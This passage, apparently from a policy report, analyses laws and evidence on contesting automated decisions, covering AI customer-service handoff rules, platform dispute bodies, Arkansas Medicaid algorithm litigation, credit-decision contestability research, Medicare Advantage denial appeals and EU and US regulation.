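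The Chamber's warning that a deadline would make agents rush is harder to dismiss. An agent who must answer the next caller within 15 minutes has a reason to end the current call early, and the earlier arithmetic on reviewers showed how expensive hasty decisions can be. The company could avoid this by hiring more agents, but that again raises the issue of cost.

On an ordinary day that cost need not be high. Suppose 100 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes 15 minutes on average. That makes 25 hours of work every hour, so 25 agents would have no slack at all. The standard formula for queues, which assumes that requests arrive at random and nobody hangs up, gives these results:

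| Agents on duty | Customers who wait more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| 26 | 29% |
| 27 | 8% |
| 28 | 2% |

If each agent costs $40 an hour, raising the number of agents from 26 to 28 costs another $80 an hour, or 80 cents for each customer who asks for a person. The company would not have to rush anyone off the phone.

If a storm doubles requests to 200 an hour, 28 agents can handle only 112. After an hour, 88 people are waiting, and the last in line will wait about 47 minutes. No airline would employ enough agents all year for its worst afternoon, so the Act sensibly allows appointments and excuses delays caused by unforeseen events. But storms that an airline faces every winter are hard to count as unforeseen.

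### Laws that regulate more than the wait

AB 1609 regulates how soon a customer reaches a person but doesn't specify what that person must do to help. Some other measures go further. AB 578, a California law on food delivery platforms that Newsom signed in October 2025, gives customers both access to a person and a right to a refund. Spain passed a general customer-service law in December 2025, and New York City proposed its own rule in October 2026.

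| Measure | Who must comply | Access to a person | What the customer must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Most businesses with revenue above $500 million | Within 15 minutes, or by appointment | Nothing specified |
| California, AB 578 | Food delivery platforms | When the automated system cannot deal with the problem | A full refund if the order is wrong or never arrives |
| Spain's customer-service law | Large companies and providers of basic services | On request, with a target of three minutes for answering calls | A response to a complaint within 15 working days |
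| New York City's proposed rule | Businesses serving New Yorkers, with no minimum size announced | In a single step, or by a stated alternative if nobody is available | Reasonable and timely help |

Food delivery is a narrow business with a few common failures, so lawmakers can set a fixed remedy, such as a refund for an order that never arrives, without knowing much about the customer. They could not easily write an equivalent rule for every dispute with every large company. Spain's response deadline is a compromise because it requires the company to answer the complaint but does not dictate the answer.

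New York City's proposal would treat a company's conduct as deceptive if it advertises customer service but repeatedly gives people irrelevant or wrong answers. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* explains that a company with an automated system and no specified route to a person would have to prove it was not acting deceptively. It would also have to keep machine-readable records of customers' conversations for at least three years. Customers would not have to justify asking for a person, and the company could not blame its technology for unlawful conduct. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation.

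Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. Conversation records could help answer that. An inspector could draw a random sample, check each answer against the company's own rules, and see which customers came back with the same complaint. This would be slow for a small shop, which is a reasonable concern because the proposal has no size threshold.

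The proposal would not help the passenger with the rescheduled flight because, Infobae reports, it does not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in late November.

Congress could fill that gap but has not. In 2025 two US senators introduced a bill that would make call-centre agents disclose where they are, or whether they are AI, and transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It is as much about where jobs are located as about remedies, and a transfer to a US agent does not help a customer who is owed money if that agent can't pay her.

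### How often a bot solves the problem

Much of the survey evidence that people dislike support bots comes from companies that work in customer service. The Assembly committee cites a white paper by Ipsos, which sells research on customer experience. In it, 88 per cent of respondents preferred to talk to a person and 35 per cent thought chatbots solved their problems effectively. The executive Ori Faran reported that in his own company's survey of 594 consumers, 81 per cent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant at once. Only 16 per cent of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. If the survey is roughly right, a company could comply with California's 15-minute rule and still lose most of the customers who wanted a person.

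How often chatbots solve problems is also a separate question from what people think of them. Older figures from the research firm Gartner, which New York's consumer agency relied on and Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* repeats, show that chatbots resolved 58 per cent of returns or cancellations but only 17 per cent of billing disputes. The rates differ because a return usually follows a known rule, whereas in a billing dispute the company's own record may be wrong, and software that relies on that record will repeat the error. An AI agent that can inspect payments and issue credits may do much better now, so the figures are better evidence of which problems are difficult than of how often bots currently fail.

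Altman claimed in 2025 that an AI support agent "does not make mistakes". The tests of agents described earlier contradict him. The experiment at Alibaba gives his side some support, because the chats that the company's agent completed alone were much shorter, though customers rated them lower. When no person is on duty, a bot may be the best service a company can offer for a simple question, and AB 1609 allows companies to use one that way.

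Companies' own resolution rates deserve more suspicion, because a company can count a conversation as resolved when the customer has given up. Pricing can add to the problem. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Deployers therefore don't pay for the software's failures, but the vendor earns nothing from a handover, so the deployer should check for itself whether the software transfers customers when it should.

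### What outside review of platforms can measure

The European Union has tried a different remedy for people shut out by online platforms. Its Digital Services Act lets users challenge the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. A suspension may threaten the livelihood of someone who sells goods through the account. Users can first go through the platform's own complaints process, which may not rely on automated decisions alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

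The European Commission reported that these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. This is not the error rate for all platform decisions, because people dispute only a tiny share of them, and those who know they broke the rules are less likely to do so.

Two invented platforms show how misleading the rate can be. Each makes a million decisions.

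| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions that users dispute | 200 | 200 |
| Correct decisions that users dispute | 200 | 200 |
| Share of disputed decisions overturned | 50% | 50% |

Platform B makes five times as many errors as Platform A, but their overturn rates are identical because a smaller share of the people Platform B wrongs complain. Perhaps its users don't know about the procedure, or its notices are unclear, as Michigan's were. For the same reason, an airline can't judge its refund software by the share of appeals it loses. It would have to check a random sample of all its refund decisions to find the error rate.

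An overturned decision also does not always mean that the original decision was found to break the rules. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decides in the user's favour by default when the platform does not supply the content in question, which encourages platforms to cooperate. Disputes are therefore most useful for finding patterns. If 40 users win cases about the same misread rule, the platform has a fault to correct, however many other users the fault affected.

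The bodies' decisions also do not bind the platform, so a user can reach an independent person, persuade them, and still remain locked out.

### When the person cannot change the outcome

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, sees the same difficulty in New York's proposal. He doubts that human representatives will solve customers' problems if they must follow a script or lack authority, and he warns that compliance costs may raise prices, National Law Review reports. AB 1609 requires only that the person provide customer service or support, so an employee who reads the software's refusal aloud would qualify, and the company could pass a 15-minute test without paying any more refunds.

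The Act's one-hour limit includes time in "escalation queues", which implies that the first person a customer reaches may not be able to help. But a customer can speak to two or three agents within the hour and still end up with the same refusal.

A rough calculation suggests that the airline would help more passengers by giving its agents more authority than by hiring more of them. Suppose its software wrongly refuses 100 passengers. Sixty ask for a person and the other 40 give up. Of the 60, 54 get through, and the agents have authority to correct the refusal in half of those cases, so 27 passengers receive their money. If the airline hires enough staff to answer everyone, the number rises to 30. If it instead keeps the same staff but lets them correct 90 per cent of the refusals they see, the number rises to about 49. Neither change helps the 40 who gave up, who still depend on the triggers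 that work without a request, such as random sampling.

Companies have reason to limit what agents can do. An employee who can pay any refund can also pay a friend, or a fraudster with a convincing story, and a customer who learns that complaining to a person always works will do it every time. These risks justify a spending limit and checks on a sample of payments, but not leaving agents with no power at all. The airline might let every agent refund up to $500 when the rules support the claim or do not address it, and send larger claims to a supervisor who must decide within a day.

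A legal duty could work the same way without dictating the outcome of each dispute. The company would have to connect the customer with someone authorised to grant the remedy she wants, or tell her who has that authority and when that person will decide. If the company still refuses, it would have to give her the reason in writing, which she could take to a tribunal, as Moffatt did with a screenshot.

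Regulators could test compliance with such a duty using the records New York wants companies to keep. They would compare how often customers reached a person with how often that person changed the software's decision. No override rate is enough alone, so they would also need to check a sample of the upheld refusals against the company's rules. If many of those refusals were wrong, the company would have to give its agents more authority or better information, even if every customer had reached an agent within 15 minutes.

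## Benefits, health care, credit and work: notice, appeal and reversal

A wrong decision about daily care is much harder to put right than a wrong decision about a refund. Arkansas paid for about 30 hours a week of home help for Ginger Elder, who is disabled, through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In March 2019, after a new assessment system had scored her needs, the state sent her a notice ending that help. She received no services from 25 March to 26 May, according to the claims summarised in *Elder v. Gillespie et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021).

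Researchers who study such decisions ask for safeguards at each stage. Together, their demands would have given Elder

1. notice that software had played a part in the decision,
2. reasons she could understand,
3. access to the evidence, so that she could check those reasons,
4. a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision,
5. a deadline for the review, and
6. repair for everyone else harmed by the same fault.

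Arkansas already had some of these on paper.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses working for the Arkansas Department of Human Services used their professional judgement to set each person's hours of care. The department then switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which calculated the hours from a standard assessment. Almost half the recipients lost services, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). Seven people who sued in state court put the average loss at 43 per cent, according to the majority opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, published on Justia.

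Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, the lawyer who brought the cases, describes the effects in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. People with quadriplegia or cerebral palsy lay in their own waste and developed bed sores because nobody was there to turn them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than nurses and pointed out that some people had gained hours. But evidence the state had to disclose in court showed the algorithm ignored some medical conditions.

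The first victory came in November 2016, when a federal court held that the department's notice letters were deficient. It ordered the department to explain each cut in plain terms, refer to the method behind it, and be as specific as practicable about the person's health. This made the cuts easier to challenge but did not stop them.

In state court, the seven claimants obtained a temporary order in February 2017 that protected only them. The department argued that they should have finished its appeals process first, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he ruled that it had not properly told the public about the change when it adopted the rule. He did not rule on whether the algorithm's results were fair, so the department could end the ban by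 repeating the procedure correctly.

The department first sought an emergency rule, which needed no public notice, and a legislative council approved it within days. Griffen suspended the rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and found the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding. The department also adopted a new rule through the proper process, and Griffen lifted the ban, as Justia reports.

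In January 2019 the department introduced the assessment that Elder faced. A nurse employed by Optum visited each person and asked set questions, and an algorithm sorted the answers into tiers. De Liban writes in a second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system found 30 per cent of people on the programme ineligible for any care.

Medicaid rules require a state to give at least ten days' notice of a cut and, if the person appeals in time, to continue their benefits until the hearing is over. Elder and two other claimants asked for their benefits to continue but lost services anyway. The department conceded this but called it a mistake, and restored the services only after the claimants sued or their lawyer got in touch. The claimants alleged that the department's computers stopped benefits automatically by the tenth day, that staff did not check in time for appeals, and that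 at least 30 people had been treated this way. Elder's help ended ten days after the date of her notice, which is consistent with the allegation, though the court had not yet tested it.

In December 2022 the Eighth Circuit allowed the case to proceed, including claims against officials personally. The state settled in 2023. De Liban reports that the state paid almost $500,000 and agreed to repair the appeals process, give better reasons for cuts and keep statistics.

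| Safeguard | What Arkansas provided |
|---|---|
| Notice | Letters, but no adequate public notice of the change to RUGs |
| Reasons | Too vague in 2016, and allegedly still inadequate in 2019 |
| Evidence | Details of the algorithm's faults, after people sued |
| A reviewer with power | A hearing |
| A deadline | Care should have continued until the hearing, but for some people it stopped |
| Repair for others | A statewide ban after more than two years, and a repaired appeals process after seven |

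Elder's success may be hard to repeat. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit (2025) rejected a suit by a Nebraska woman who said the state had ended her Medicaid without proper notice. States are generally immune from such suits in federal court unless the claimant seeks to stop a continuing violation. Elder's care was due for reassessment under the same system, so the court could treat the threat as continuing, but it saw the Nebraska case as a complaint about a past wrong.

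### How 43 disputes ended

Arkansas is one of 43 public disputes that Pi and colleagues examined. They include arguments over welfare, hiring, facial recognition and copyright, and in each one identifiable people made specific demands of an institution. Counting the entries in their case table gives these totals:

| Time to resolution | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Same year | 13 |
| One or two years | 10 |
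| Three to eight years | 4 |
| Still going in 2026 | 16 |

Three of the 13 shortest disputes produced little or no change. The longest began in Idaho in 2012, when disabled people challenged the formula used to set their Medicaid budgets. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The claimants then argued that, whatever the formula contained, they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts. This led to a 2017 settlement that required Idaho to replace the formula, but the state had not fully implemented the replacement 14 years after the case began. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it.

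Institutions abandoned the disputed system in 16 cases, but the people affected received compensation or recovered what they had lost in only seven. Some disputes, such as one over a planned data centre, involved no individual losses. Even so, the difference shows that withdrawing a system does not automatically repair the harm it has done.

In August 2020, the United Kingdom reversed an algorithm's decisions within days. The algorithm had downgraded nearly 40 per cent of A-level results, the school-leaving grades used for university admission. After protests, the government restored the grades that teachers had given. Pi and colleagues attribute quick resolutions like this partly to obvious harm, a clearly responsible institution and a ready alternative. Arkansas also had an alternative, because its nurses had done the job until 2016, so an alternative helps only if officials are willing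 to return to it.

Responsibility is often less clear in employment. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that it supplied a tool and that its customers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected part of that defence in 2024 and let the discrimination case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In Houston, teachers could not examine the formula that rated their performance. They settled a three-year lawsuit in 2017, when the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge them.

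Pi and colleagues relied on published material, so they would have missed people who gave up quietly or settled in private. Their collection is better evidence of how institutions resist challenges than of how often challenges succeed.

### Why an explanation is not enough

The Houston teachers knew their scores, and the Arkansas recipients eventually received clearer letters, but having that information is different from being able to prove a decision wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) illustrates the problem with a woman whose loan application fails because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She knows why the lender refused her, but she can't check its figures, compare herself with similar applicants or find out whether correcting an error would change the result.

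Stewart, an independent researcher, identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may receive

- no reason,
- a reason but no evidence,
- evidence but nowhere to take it,
- a hearing with no standard for deciding who is right, or
- a successful hearing that changes nothing.

Most laws and technical research address decisions given without reasons. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 19 countries and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence, to see how much having it matters.

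| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, 93 per cent of challengers with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 9 per cent of those without. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all lost. Evidence did not help when the law did not recognise the claim. The six people who lost despite full access had all sued online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what users post.

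These percentages almost certainly exaggerate the effect of access, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for someone with a good case. One person did all the coding, and some totals differ between tables. The study does show that people rarely win without evidence, but not how many more would win with it.

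Stewart proposes a right to test the system. Within 30 days of a refusal, the person could submit up to 50 altered copies of her application to the same version of the model and see how the score changes. In his example, a hiring program rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. With this right, a recipient in Arkansas could have added a medical condition to her assessment and seen that her hours stayed the same, without waiting for a court to order disclosure.

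However, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a reason to doubt that such a test would settle Maria's case. If her graduation year should make no difference, the two results can't both be right, but the model's mistake could be accepting the altered application rather than rejecting the real one. Such comparisons show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but not necessarily in it.

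To say what would be enough, they separate three decisions that people often confuse. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ:

- the actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the bank's record of the applicant and p̂ is its model's estimate,
- the decision that the facts support is to lend if p(x) > τ, where x is the accurate record and p is the true probability, and
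- the ideal decision is to lend if y = 1, meaning that she would in fact repay.

An applicant has grounds for a challenge if the actual decision differs from either of the others. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that, by a bank's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a refusal. For example, the threshold might be 0.90 and the model might score an applicant at 0.84.

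The simplest evidence is an error in the record. If the file lists a debt she has already paid, and removing it raises her score to 0.93, the bank should approve the loan. She might also have relevant information that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job. The least familiar kind of evidence is "predictive multiplicity", in which equally accurate models produce different decisions about her. If the bank could have chosen any of ten such models, and six would have approved her, then her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model. But a bank that reversed every such refusal would lend to more people than it had planned, so it might reasonably prefer to send these cases to human review.

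This criticism does not defeat Stewart's proposal, because his test gives Maria an appeal and makes the employer explain itself, but does not automatically reverse the decision. The test would also help the loan applicant show that the paid debt had changed her result. Companies might make their software behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and concedes that many people would need professional help to choose useful tests.

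The cost may be manageable. Americans already file about 8 million disputes a year under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, or about 4 for every 100 of the 200 million people who use credit. At Stewart's estimate of $5 to $10 each, handling them costs $40 million to $80 million a year. That excludes the cost of building the tests and keeping old versions of each model.

### Medicare Advantage and the denials nobody appeals

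American health insurance has unusually good data on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover older and disabled people in place of the government's own Medicare programme. Insurers must approve payment for many treatments beforehand, a step called prior authorization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

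Newer figures come from data that insurers must now publish themselves. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* covers standard requests in 2025:

| Type of plan | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

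The rise from 7.7 to 12 per cent does not mean that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter, because the two figures come from data compiled in different ways. The 2025 analysis covered only 14 insurers, with about 71 million members across all three types of plan, and separated standard from urgent requests, according to MedCity News' *KFF* (2026). The 2024 data, which were reported to the government, left out withdrawn and dismissed requests and claims for care already received, as Becker's *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* explains. Neither dataset shows which denials involved an algorithm.

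As with the platform disputes, the success rate of appeals does not show what share of all denials were wrong. Of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal, and insurers reversed about 93 of those. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least that many were wrong. The total could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 885.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
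|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 9% |
| One in five | 270 | 27% |
| Four in five | 801 | 80% |
| All | 978 | 98% |

The appeals data are compatible with every row. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the true rate lower than 80 per cent. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, however strong their case. Even the 9 per cent is uncertain, because an insurer may make a reasonable denial and then reverse it when a doctor sends a missing document.

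Here too, a random sample would narrow the range. If independent clinicians examined 400 unappealed denials and found 80 to be wrong, the error rate among all unappealed denials would be 20 per cent, give or take four points. The clinicians could also compare denials that involved software with those that did not.

The best-known lawsuit over an insurance algorithm is a class action that patients' families brought against UnitedHealth in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company used the program to cut off care wrongly, and that it had a 90 per cent error rate because about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. That rate is based only on denials that were appealed, so it doesn't measure the error rate across all denials.

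According to Pi and colleagues, UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict only advises the people who make decisions. In September 2025 a judge refused the company's request to limit what it had to disclose about the algorithm. The case was still unresolved in 2026. If the families obtain a full set of predictions and outcomes, they could measure the error rate directly, including for patients who never appealed. They could also test the company's claim that the program only advises by checking how often staff departed from its estimate.

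### What the laws require

Federal regulators said in February 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers may not deny coverage based on an algorithm alone. Like many laws in this field, this rule addresses decisions in which no person takes part. Lawmakers have adopted different parts of what researchers ask for.

| Rule | What it adopts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A human review and a chance to contest the decision | Most decisions in which a person plays a real part, and any right to test the system |
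| EU AI Act | Notice, human oversight, an explanation and some impact assessments | A right to have a person reverse the decision |
| California's privacy rules | Notice, an explanation, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | Government agencies, and repair for others |
| California's 2026 law on firing by AI | A person's involvement in a dismissal | Decisions other than those about an employee's job |
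| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Impact assessments, reasons, correction of data and a human appeal | Everything, in practice, because lawmakers replaced it before it took effect |
| US federal agency rules | Testing, human oversight and appeal | Notice, an opt-out and private companies |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the oldest of these rules and gives individuals the most direct claim. An organisation may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects "solely" by automated means unless a contract requires it, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

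The word "solely" leaves room for the superficial human approval that Green criticised. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed that gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Stewart points out that the court did not address whether the person being scored can test the score.

The EU AI Act puts more of the burden on organisations before anything goes wrong. Builders of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, must design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score applicants, must assess how a system will affect people's rights before they use it. The Act also gives affected people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a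 decision, but they would have to use other laws, such as the GDPR, to get the decision reversed.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives employers and lenders longer to prepare, but people whose applications fail in the meantime must rely on older laws.

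California's privacy regulator has set rules for businesses that use software in place of human judgement for important decisions about work, credit, housing or health care. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using the software and explain the decision on request. They must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person who understands the system and has authority to overturn the result.

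The two options would affect very different numbers of people. An opt-out keeps the software from making the decision, while an appeal requires someone to notice a mistake and pursue it. If Californians appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients, nearly nine in ten adverse decisions would stand without review. The appeal is still worth having, especially for people who did not realise the first notice was important. California's privacy law exempts much medical and credit-report data, so the rules cover less of health care and lending than their wording suggests.

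California's 2026 law bars employers from firing workers by AI alone. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on workplace software in October 2025. The new law will add little protection if a manager can comply by signing a list of names. The ban also doesn't by itself give workers access to the evidence or a right to appeal.

Colorado's 2024 Act would have covered private decisions in most of the areas in this section. It required deployers to assess the risk of discrimination, give reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct false data and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Gaikwad and colleagues note that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it was due to take effect on 30 June.

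Gaikwad and colleagues report that a 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal when they used AI in important decisions. Its replacement, the April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, kept the appeal but removed notice and the opt-out. A claimant can therefore appeal a decision without knowing that software contributed to it, and may not think to ask for the evidence that would expose an error.

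They also distinguish between agencies' duties and rights that individuals can use. Under North Carolina's framework, for example, agencies must notify people whom AI may affect, but a resident who receives no notice can't rely on the framework to demand one. The federal memoranda likewise instruct agencies, while Article 22 gives individuals a right.

None of these rules clearly requires an organisation that loses an appeal to look for other people affected by the same fault. Suppose an insurer's software misapplies a rule and wrongly denies care to 200 patients. At the 2024 rate, 23 of them would appeal. Even if all 23 won, the other 177 would remain without the care. The insurer has the records it needs to find them, so the law could require it to reopen every similar case once it has reversed a certain number of denials for the same reason.

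### Persistence and delay

A common objection to any system built around appeals is that it rewards people with time, confidence or a lawyer. The 177 patients illustrate this, and Stewart's cases support it. Government agencies obtained evidence in every resolved case they brought. Among people with private lawyers or none, nine had no access to evidence, and only one of those nine succeeded. In Arkansas, some people who had already filed valid appeals themselves got their care back after a lawyer contacted the department.

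Better notices would help somewhat, since the appeal rate can change. According to KFF, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that led to an appeal rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. But nearly nine in ten denials still go unchallenged, so patients also need random checks and the reopening of similar cases.

A more demanding answer is to have a person review every decision, but this could delay help for patients who are entitled to it. If a clinician needed 20 minutes per case, reviewing all 53 million requests would take almost 18 million hours a year, or about 9,800 clinicians working full-time. Unless insurers hired that many, patients whose treatment the software could have approved at once would have to wait.

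Reviewing only the 4.1 million denials would take about 760 clinicians. Approvals could go out immediately, and only people who would otherwise have been refused would wait longer. Medicare's rules already require a physician or another qualified professional to review denials on medical grounds, yet most appeals succeed. The quality of the review therefore matters at least as much as whether it happens, and the planted test cases described earlier would be one way to measure that quality.

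Continuing a benefit during the review removes most of the harm from delay for people who already receive it, but doesn't help new applicants. An agency could pay new applicants provisionally once a deadline passes, but if it later rejects a claim, it must either absorb the loss or demand the money back from someone who has probably spent it. Robodebt showed the harm that demanding repayment on weak evidence can cause. Provisional payment is easiest to justify where the sums are small or where going without would cause serious harm.

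Elder went without help for about nine weeks, or roughly 270 hours of care. At an assumed $20 an hour, continuing her care until the hearing would have cost Arkansas about $5,400, and the state would have lost that money only if the hearing had gone against her. In June 2020 the department withdrew the decision and gave her a new plan with about 30 hours of care a week.
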